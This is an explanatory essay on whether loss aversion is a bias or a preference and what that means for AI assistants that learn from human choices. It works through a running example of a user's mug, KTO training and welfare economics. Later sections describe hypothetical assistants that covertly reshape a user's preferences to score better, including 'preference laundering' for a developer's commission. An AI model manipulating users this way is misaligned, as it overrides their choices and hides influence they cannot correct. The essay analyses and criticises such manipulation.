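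These are good reasons to model biases, but they don't show that loss aversion is a bias. Chan and colleagues wrote the true reward functions themselves and then added loss aversion as a distortion, so a learner in their simulations was right to remove it. They note that planning with the altered rewards is equivalent to planning rationally when those rewards are the true ones. If they had included the extra weight on losses in the true reward functions, the simulated people would have behaved identically, and a learner that removed the weight would have been wrong.

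They used simulations partly because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. Asking people about it would require assumptions about which biases affected their answers, and researchers would not find out if those assumptions were wrong.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) later worked out how far a person's behavior can depart from each standard model before a learner using that model draws false conclusions. Their results are useful because every practical model of human choice is somewhat wrong. But applying them to Ana requires knowing what would count as a false conclusion about her, and the two views disagree about that.

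### Prospect theory inside language model training

Developers often train language models on people's comparisons of two answers, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method usually assumes the chance of someone preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, through the same S-shaped formula as noisy rationality. The formula has no term for systematic error.

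If developers trained an assistant this way on Ana's choices and recorded whether she meant to keep each good, the reward would include the extra $5. The developers would then be using the no-error model without anyone having argued for it. If they didn't record her purpose, her switching between $5 and $10 would look like noise, and the assistant might learn a value in between.

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization or KTO, that has prospect theory built in. It needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let r measure how much more likely the model in training is to give an answer than the original model was, and let z be a reference point. The value of an answer is

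λ_D × σ(β(r − z)) if the label is good, and λ_U × σ(β(z − r)) if it is bad,

where σ is the S-shaped function, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs set the weight of good and bad answers. Training pushes these values up, so the model becomes more likely to give good answers and less likely to give bad ones.

Despite its name, KTO does not imply either view of Ana's mug. Its reference point measures how far the model has moved from the original and does not depend on what a user owns or expects. Both λs are 1 by default, so there is no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend changing them mainly to balance the data. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, they would give each good answer 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one. In total, the good answers then count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones, so any extra weight goes to good answers, the reverse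 of loss aversion. They suggest that extra weight on bad answers might work better for tasks such as preventing toxic language.

KTO matched or beat a leading method based on comparisons, for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Removing the reference point from its formula cut one model's score on a set of math problems from 53.5 to 49.5, and replacing the formula's curve with a straight line cut the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1. These results show that the formula is good for training, but they are not evidence about how people value text. Ethayarajh and colleagues think a function based on gambles for money is "almost certainly different" from the right one.

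They also prove a smaller result related to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 3 under one reward function and −3 and −1 under another. The difference is 2 in each case, so the two reward functions predict the same comparisons. But if the reference point is fixed at 0, both answers are gains under the first function and losses under the second. People's comparisons alone therefore aren't enough to determine the values that prospect theory would give the answers.

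Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, added another part of prospect theory, the tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. They proved that a common safeguard in training, which limits how much one update can change a model, is a special case of this distortion. With their method, models trained on a fixed set of answers followed instructions as well as models trained on answers they generated during training, which are slower and more expensive to produce. They had to assume that people misjudge probabilities for text as they do for money, because measuring this over so many possible answers is impractical.

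### Choices, instructions and borrowed preferences

An assistant could instead learn from written instructions, and Ana might leave the extra $5 out of hers if she doesn't stand by it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave one agent a person's choices and another agent the same person's instructions, and checked how well each predicted that person's choices in 13 new pairs.

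| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her choices | 73% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |

As few as two well-chosen earlier choices were as useful as the written instructions. AI-written instructions did nearly as well as the choices themselves, so Ellis and Huang conclude that the main problem was that people struggled to put their preferences into words. People were also poor at telling which agent would serve them better. When one agent was more accurate, only 56 percent picked it, which is not clearly better than guessing.

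Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people who broke expected utility theory most often, for example by preferring a sure prize to a gamble but switching to the gamble when both became less likely by the same factor. Each such pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Someone who thinks the patterns are errors would say that the choices included errors the instructions left out.

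The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because it scores both agents by whether they match people's later choices. Suppose Ana writes "sell anything for more than its use is worth to me" and then refuses $7 for her mug. An agent that followed her instruction would be scored as wrong on this choice, even if the instruction expressed what she really wanted. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices conflict. They studied only lotteries, so we don't know how often people's instructions would leave out their reluctance to give up things they own.

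When choices and instructions conflict, an agent's behavior may depend on who built it. Ellis and Huang gave agents both and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. So two assistants with the same information about Ana could treat her mug differently because of how their developers trained them.

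A language model may also have its own attitude to losses. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Newer and larger models gave rational answers more often to questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, but less often to the six questions about preferences. Newer models' answers were also more like those of most people. This similarity also increased with model size, but that increase was not statistically significant.

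On the question about loss aversion, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model gave the rational answer every time, while Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer 66 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88 percent of the time. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Telling the tested models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only about 4 percentage points.

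Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human. If so, a model's loss aversion is copied from human choices and gives no independent reason to respect them. An assistant that filled gaps in Ana's record with its own guesses about what she would want might predict her $10 price correctly without learning anything about whether the price reflects an error. The study's labels also assume a view on whether loss aversion is an error. In the study, "rational" means consistent with expected utility theory, so an answer that shows loss aversion counts as a bias by definition.

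### Evidence that could separate the two models

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what a person does, so it does not rule out using evidence about how the person decides. They illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob is playing with great confidence. She bets. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Either goal would explain her bet, though the two are opposites in this hand.

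If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was pursuing money or Bob. We would conclude that it was money if the code estimated her chances from the cards and bet when they were good, and Bob if it studied his behavior and bet when he seemed likely to win. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if we know what the parts of the program represent, and nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain.

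The method is also less decisive for Ana than for Alice. Suppose we learned that she first values the mug at $5, then doubles the figure when she pictures handing it over. Someone who cared about the loss could reason in the same two steps, even though the doubling might look like a distortion added at the last moment. Knowing why she doubles the figure would help more. The loss plays a part in her reasoning if she does it because she imagines her kitchen without the mug, but the extra $5 has little to do with the loss if she is following a habit of never accepting a first offer.

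Other kinds of evidence can separate the models too, but each depends on an assumption that her choices can't supply.

| Evidence | Favors the error model | Favors the no-error model | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ana believes about the sale | Her price rests on a false belief | She has the facts right and still asks $10 | Choices based on a misunderstanding don't count |
| How she feels afterwards | She soon stops minding | She minds about as much as losing $5 | Feelings measure welfare |
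| Her verdict on her two prices | She drops the extra $5 | She keeps it | Careful reflection has authority |
| How she arrives at her price | She follows a habit unrelated to the loss | She thinks about being without the mug | What she values has to figure in her reasoning |

The assumption about misunderstandings is the least controversial, since both views share it. The one about feelings is more contentious, but Bernheim doesn't need it, because he uses reported feelings only as clues to people's informed choices. He would add bodily signs such as facial expression and blood pressure, so that several imperfect measures can be combined without anyone having to decide which one is welfare. He reports that this approach predicts choices much more accurately than taking people's ratings at face value. But if Ana already understands her options, the method predicts that she will refuse $7,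 as both models already did.

Bernheim also doubts that surveys would settle the argument between Norman and Norma. Reported happiness would probably rise with both scales in their formula, because better options also tend to be more noticeable. Ana's reports might be just as hard to interpret if she felt worse after a sale, but by less than $5.

A learner can still combine weak clues. Suppose the assistant considers the two models equally likely and asks Ana whether she would mind coming home to find the mug sold. It expects her to say yes with 80 percent probability if the no-error model is right and 40 percent if the error model is right, since she might then only be repeating the same mistake. If she says yes, the assistant should raise its probability for the no-error model from one-half to two-thirds, whereas her prices left it unchanged. But it couldn't get the 80 and 40 percent figures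 by studying how other people answer unless somebody had already decided which of those people were making a mistake.

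## What a learner should do under each view, and when unsure

Ana's answers can shift the odds her assistant gives to the two models, but they will rarely settle which model is right. The assistant still has to respond to the $7 offer, and to do that sensibly it needs to know how much Ana stands to gain or lose on each view, and whether any action would help her on both.

Reck and Seibold (2026) take this approach to government policy in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*. They leave open whether loss aversion is a bias, represent the answer as a number in their formula, and check which conclusions change when that number changes.

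### A welfare formula with an adjustable weight

They write a person's welfare as

W = intrinsic utility + π × gain-loss utility.

The normative weight π is 0 if gain-loss utility is a bias and 1 if it is a preference. It affects only how we evaluate Ana's choices, because gain-loss utility always influences those choices in full. Her welfare is 5 dollars if she keeps the mug she meant to keep and 7 − 5π dollars if she sells it for $7, so selling changes her welfare by 2 − 5π dollars.

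A government can influence people by moving their reference point or by changing a price. Reck and Seibold show that the value of π can determine whether a price change is judged good or bad but, under certain assumptions, not whether a new reference point is.

In their simplest case, a person buys x units of a good at price p and spends the rest of her money, y, on other things. She chooses x to maximize

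u(x) + y − Λ(r − x),

where the last term applies only if x is below her reference point r. Λ (capital lambda) is the extra weight on each missing unit, and each additional unit adds less to u than the one before.

If she didn't compare her purchase to a reference point, she would buy the amount a at which one more unit is worth exactly its price, so u′(a) = p. When she is below her reference point, each extra unit also reduces her loss, so she buys a larger amount b, at which u′(b) + Λ = p. The effect of slightly lowering the reference point depends on where it starts.

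| Reference point | What she buys | Welfare gain per unit of reduction, π = 0 | Welfare gain per unit of reduction, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below a | a | 0 | 0 |
| Between a and b | r | p − u′(r) | p − u′(r) |
| Above b | b | 0 | Λ |

In the middle row, her only reason for buying more than *a* is to avoid a loss. A lower reference point lets her stop sooner, which saves her *p* on a unit worth less than *p* to her. She feels no loss before or after, so π makes no difference. In the bottom row, she buys the same amount but falls short of the reference point by less, which helps her only if feelings of loss count. No entry is negative, so lowering the reference point never reduces her welfare.

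Raising the price is different. If she is below her reference point, each extra dollar on the price changes her welfare by

−x − (1 − π)Λx′(p),

where x′(p), the change in her purchases, is negative. The first term is the cost of paying more, which a government could offset by returning the money from a tax. The other term is a benefit from buying less, and it exists only if π is 0, because only then was she buying too much. In this range, the best tax is Λ per unit if π is 0 and nothing if π is 1.

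Both results apply to Ana's mug. If she starts thinking of it as something to trade rather than keep, her reference point falls from one mug to none. At an offer of $4, she keeps the mug in either frame, so nothing changes. At $7, she now sells and gains $2 on both views. At $12, she would have sold anyway, so the only change is that she avoids a loss. Avoiding it is worth $5 if π is 1 and nothing if π is 0.

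Suppose instead that she still means to keep the mug and a third party adds $4 to the $7 offer. She sells for $11. After we subtract the third party's $4, the total effect is 2 − 5π, a gain of $2 if the extra weight is a bias and a loss of $3 if it is a preference.

These results assume that outcomes are certain, an extra dollar is always worth a dollar to her, she has no other biases, and she takes her reference point as given. They also assume that the pain of a loss is proportional to its size. If the tenth missing unit hurt less than the first, someone far below a high reference point might overbuy less than someone closer to hers, so lowering her reference point could harm her when π is 0.

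The direction of the distortion also matters. Reck and Seibold point out that the same choices could come from a person who weights losses correctly but undervalues gains. Ana's mug would then be worth $10, she would undervalue it by half in the trading frame, and a higher reference point would be the one that never makes her worse off. They think psychology and neuroscience favor loss aversion over this alternative, but nobody has tested which explanation holds for kept and traded mugs.

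### Retirement in Germany

Reck and Seibold applied the model to German workers born in 1946, whose normal retirement age was 65. Official letters presented this as the normal time to retire, so working longer may have felt like losing free time. About thirty times as many people stopped work in the month they reached that age as would be expected if retirements followed a smooth pattern across ages, even though the pension rules rewarded working longer. From such patterns, they estimate that working past 65 felt like an extra burden equal to 46 percent of gross pay.

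They then simulated two reforms that would each raise the average retirement age by 4.5 months. Moving the normal retirement age to 66 lowers the reference point for leisure, because people expect a shorter retirement. A larger pension bonus for each year of delay makes leisure more expensive.

| Reform | Change in total welfare per worker, π = 0 | Change in total welfare per worker, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|
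| Normal retirement age from 65 to 66 | +€7,638 | +€8,749 |
| Bonus for delay from 6 to 10.4 percent a year | +€8,219 | −€523 |

The totals include the effect on the pension system's finances. The best bonus would be 20.4 percent a year if loss aversion is a bias and 7.8 percent if it is a preference.

The simulations are weaker evidence for a higher retirement age than the table suggests, because the agreement in the first row comes mostly from the model's assumptions. Taken literally, simple loss aversion implies that the age should be raised as far as possible, but Reck and Seibold doubt that workers would accept 80 as a normal retirement age.

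They also tried a version in which workers compare both their income and their leisure with what they would have by retiring at the normal age. Raising that age then lowers the standard for leisure but raises the one for income. The total gain from raising it to 66 was €7,630 if π is 0 but only €2,713 if π is 1. In the supplement to the published paper, workers lose €4,973 each if π is 1, and the total is positive only because of the pension system's gain. So even the case for moving a reference point is less secure when people can feel losses in more than one dimension.

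### Selling when the assistant is unsure

Let q be the probability the assistant gives to the view that Ana's extra $5 is a preference. The expected effect of selling the mug she meant to keep for $7 is

2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q dollars.

The assistant should therefore sell only if q is below 0.4. More generally, it should accept any offer above 5 + 5q dollars, which is $7.50 when q = 0.5.

The assistant can use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask Ana. At q = 0.5, it would keep the mug, since selling loses 50 cents on average. If a question could settle the matter, then half the time Ana's answer would lead the assistant to sell and gain her $2. The question is therefore worth up to $1, and the assistant should not ask if the interruption would bother her more than that. Such a question is worth the most, $1.20, when q is 0.4.

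Real questions are less informative. Suppose the assistant asks Ana whether she would mind coming home to find the mug sold, with the same 80 and 40 percent chances of a yes as before, and q starts at 0.5. If she says yes, the assistant keeps the mug, as it would have without asking. If she says no, q falls to one-quarter, so selling gains her 75 cents on average. The chance of a no is 40 percent, so the question is worth 30 cents. That is hardly enough to justify interrupting her, but the answer would be worth more if it also applied to her other belongings.

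These averages assume that a dollar of welfare counts the same on both views. This is true by construction in Reck and Seibold's model, where money for other things adds to welfare dollar for dollar whatever π is. It is also a natural assumption for Ana, since $7 buys the same groceries on either view. But someone might think it worse to override what a person cares about than to miss a gain of the same size. If each dollar lost on the preference view counted double, the assistant should sell for $7 only if q were below 0.25.

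Bernheim's more basic objection would be that if Ana has no true price between $5 and $10, q is the probability of a fact that doesn't exist. The assistant could still use q to make its choices consistent, but it wouldn't be estimating her real welfare.

### Four policies compared

Suppose offers for Ana's mug are spread evenly between nothing and $20, and the mug is worth $5 to her, not counting any loss from giving it up. The assistant could follow whichever frame she is in, correct her price to $5 in both frames, or sell only when she would sell in both. It could also ask her whenever her choice would depend on the frame. The table shows each policy's average gain per offer, compared with never selling.

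| Policy | Means to keep the mug, bias | Means to keep the mug, preference | Holds the mug for trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow her frame | $5.00 | $2.50 | $5.63 |
| Correct to $5 | $5.63 | $1.88 | $5.63 |
| Act only where both frames agree | $5.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Ask, if her answer settles the matter | $5.63 | $2.50 | $5.63 |

For a mug she means to keep, correcting does better on average than following her frame if q is below 0.5, and worse if q is above 0.5. An assistant that knows q can do better than either by accepting offers above 5 + 5q. At q = 0.5 this adds about 16 cents per offer, which is small given how hard q is to estimate.

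Acting only where the frames agree never does better here than following Ana's frame. But the table assumes the mug is worth $5, and the cautious policy protects her if that is wrong. If the mug is worth $10 and thinking like a trader makes her overlook half its value, an assistant that follows her frame will sell it for $7 and cost her $3.

Asking Ana does best before we account for the interruption. But the assistant would learn nothing by asking "Shall I sell it for $7?", because Ana would refuse on either view. It has to ask about the extra $5, for example by showing her both prices.

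### Learners that allow for options a person can't compare

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies when an assistant should leave a decision to the person it serves. In the paper's model, the assistant learns from her stated preferences and can then act, do nothing, or let her decide. Letting her decide is always best if she makes no errors and the assistant is unsure what she wants, but never best if she sometimes makes errors and the assistant is certain what she wants. In 1,000 simulations, an assistant that kept a single best estimate of her preferences never left the decision to her.

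Benavoli and colleagues show that a rational person who values things in two ways will look error-prone if developers always make her pick one of two answers, because the weight she gives each way can vary between choices. This result matters for people with incomplete preferences, who can't rank some pairs of options.

Suppose Ana sometimes thinks of the mug as worth $5 and sometimes as worth $10, and makes each choice by averaging the two, with weight w on the lower figure. She sells for $7 if w is above 0.6 and refuses if it is below. If w varies around one-half, a learner will conclude that the mug is worth about $7.50 to her and that she is careless. An assistant that became certain of this figure would sell the mug for $8 without consulting her, although she would lose $2 by her higher valuation.

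As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues let people say that they can't compare two options. The assistant then acts by itself only when one option is better by every valuation, as Bernheim and Rangel's P* would suggest. Benavoli and colleagues expect it to consult people more often. Consulting Ana is more useful to her than silently doing nothing, since she can decide what to do about the remaining offers.

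But the model treats a person's errors as random noise, while loss aversion pushes her the same way every time. If the assistant passed the $7 offer on to Ana on a day when she meant to keep the mug, she would refuse it even if the extra weight she gives to losing the mug were a mistake. Letting her decide respects her authority over the mug, but it doesn't correct a systematic error.

### The case for changing Ana's frame

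If an assistant only wants Ana to be as well off as possible, it seems to do better than all of these policies by persuading her to think of the mug as stock for sale. She then accepts the $7 and is $2 better off, whether the extra weight was a bias or a preference. At q = 0.5, that is twice the $1 that a perfect answer to a question was worth, and the assistant doesn't have to learn anything about what she values.

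By the same reasoning, the assistant should encourage Ana to think of everything she owns, not just the mug, as stock. More strangely, in a version of Reck and Seibold's model that adds pleasure from gains, the best reference point is as low as possible if π is 1, so the assistant should teach her to expect nothing and enjoy whatever she gets.

Few people would want such an assistant, and they might object that the argument leaves out any benefit from being attached to one's belongings, such as the contentment that Quigley describes. The argument also assumes that the trading frame gives the mug its true value. If there is a chance s that the mug is really worth $10, persuading her to sell for $7 gains her 2 − 5s dollars on average, which is negative when s is above 0.4.

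The most important gap is that the calculation uses the preferences Ana has after the assistant has changed them. On the preference view, selling the mug for $7 would leave her $3 worse off by her earlier preferences, when she meant to keep it. Hearing then that she would later be content with the sale may not reassure her, just as she might not be reassured to hear that a pill could stop her caring about a friend. So the two views agree on persuasion only if we evaluate the sale by the preferences she has after being persuaded.

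### Whose preferences should judge the result?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general. In one of its examples, a woman asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her, and she ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

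Carroll and colleagues model a person's preferences as part of the world that an AI system's actions can change. The preferences a person could come to have may conflict over what the system should do, so someone has to choose which ones count. They compare eight ways of choosing. The table applies these to the $7 offer, assuming that persuasion has no downside for Ana and that she would otherwise still intend to keep the mug.

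| Preferences that judge the assistant's actions | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Persuade her, then sell |
| Hers at the end | Persuade her, then sell |
| Hers at the start | Keep the mug |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | Keep the mug |
| Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | Keep the mug |
| Hers now, looking only one step ahead | Keep the mug |
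| One set that someone has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice |
| All those she could come to have | Keep the mug |

The rows that favor persuasion are close to common practice. Carroll and colleagues liken the first to recommender systems that maximize clicks over time, and the second to the standard way of training chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them. Neither method requires a developer to decide that Ana should care less about her mug. Training rewards persuasion if it raises the score and the system can discover this.

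Looking further ahead can strengthen the incentive. Suppose persuading Ana would irritate her as much as losing $3. Persuading her isn't worth it for one $2 gain, but it is if she becomes willing to sell two such objects. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if one change in a person's preferences would permanently raise the average score the system can reach, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause that change.

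Judging everything by Ana's original preferences avoids this persuasion, but if she later decided by herself to clear out her kitchen, the assistant would still refuse the $7 and might even try to talk her back into keeping the mug. The standard in the last row is the most cautious. It allows an action only if every set of preferences she could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing, so the assistant could accept $12 but not $7. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may often permit only inaction.

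Carroll and colleagues also note that a different story can make the same influence look good without changing any of the numbers. Suppose Ana has kept so many things that she can hardly move around her home, and she has asked for help letting them go. Persuading her to see the mug as stock then looks helpful. Her preferences about mugs and money may be the same as before, but she also has a preference about being influenced. Carroll and colleagues say their model can't express such preferences directly, and suggest that adding them could help distinguish legitimate influence.

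### Help or manipulation?

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it has to be secret. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person toward an objective hidden from her. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) puts more weight on whose interests the influence serves. Under its definition, influence is manipulation if it exploits how people think or feel mainly for the benefit of the system or its designer. It says influence may be acceptable when it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves her free to refuse.

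If the assistant quietly calls the mug "inventory" for a month, purely for Ana's benefit, that is manipulation under a definition based on secrecy but may not be under one based only on who benefits. Either way, it fails the test of transparency. We think the secrecy is a serious objection even if the assistant is right about the $2, because Ana couldn't correct the assistant if it were wrong.

The problem is worse if the assistant's developer earns a commission on sales. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want toward its own ends while appearing to serve them. After a year of such influence, Ana's record would show her happily selling her belongings, and an assistant that learned from it would find no sign of a problem.

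A personal assistant would also be well placed to influence her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI-generated content is more persuasive when people have interacted with the system for longer and in more personal ways. It adds that manipulation can be hard to detect in practice.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want, because every way of presenting options draws attention to some of them. The assistant has to describe the $7 offer somehow, and "someone wants to buy your mug" may put Ana in a different frame from "there is a buyer for one of your items". The paper therefore proposes limits on influence instead of a ban, and several of these limits apply to Ana's case.

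The assistant shouldn't make her factual beliefs less accurate, so it may tell her that she has three similar mugs but not that everyone sells theirs. A cap should limit how far and how fast it moves her preferences from where they would otherwise have gone, and the result should be one she later endorses. When the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, perhaps by selling the mug with a right of return.

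The last condition is weak by itself, because successful persuasion would make Ana endorse the sale. The cap on influence is meant to catch such cases, but Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure a change in preferences and how much change to allow. Persuading her to sell one mug would probably stay under any reasonable cap, but gradually changing how she feels about everything she owns might not, even if each step was small.

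Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by assuming that the assistant has no influence on the person's preferences. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), those preferences can change from round to round, but their sequence is fixed before the game begins. The paper proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn without this restriction. Ana's assistant can't assume that its words have no effect, but before it mentions any offer, it can record whether she means to keep the mug. That would stop it from creating a frame and then claiming to follow it.

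The assistant can also ask permission. It might tell Ana that some people find it easier to part with things they think of as stock, that she would probably be about $2 better off selling, and that she is free to ignore the suggestion. Ana should answer while she still means to keep the mug, since her approval afterwards could result from the persuasion. If she agrees, the assistant has her consent before it influences her, which is the main thing missing from the secret version.

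Many people might refuse. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. If Ana would pay more than $2 to keep her assistant from trying to change her attachments, persuading her leaves her worse off even if the sale goes as planned.
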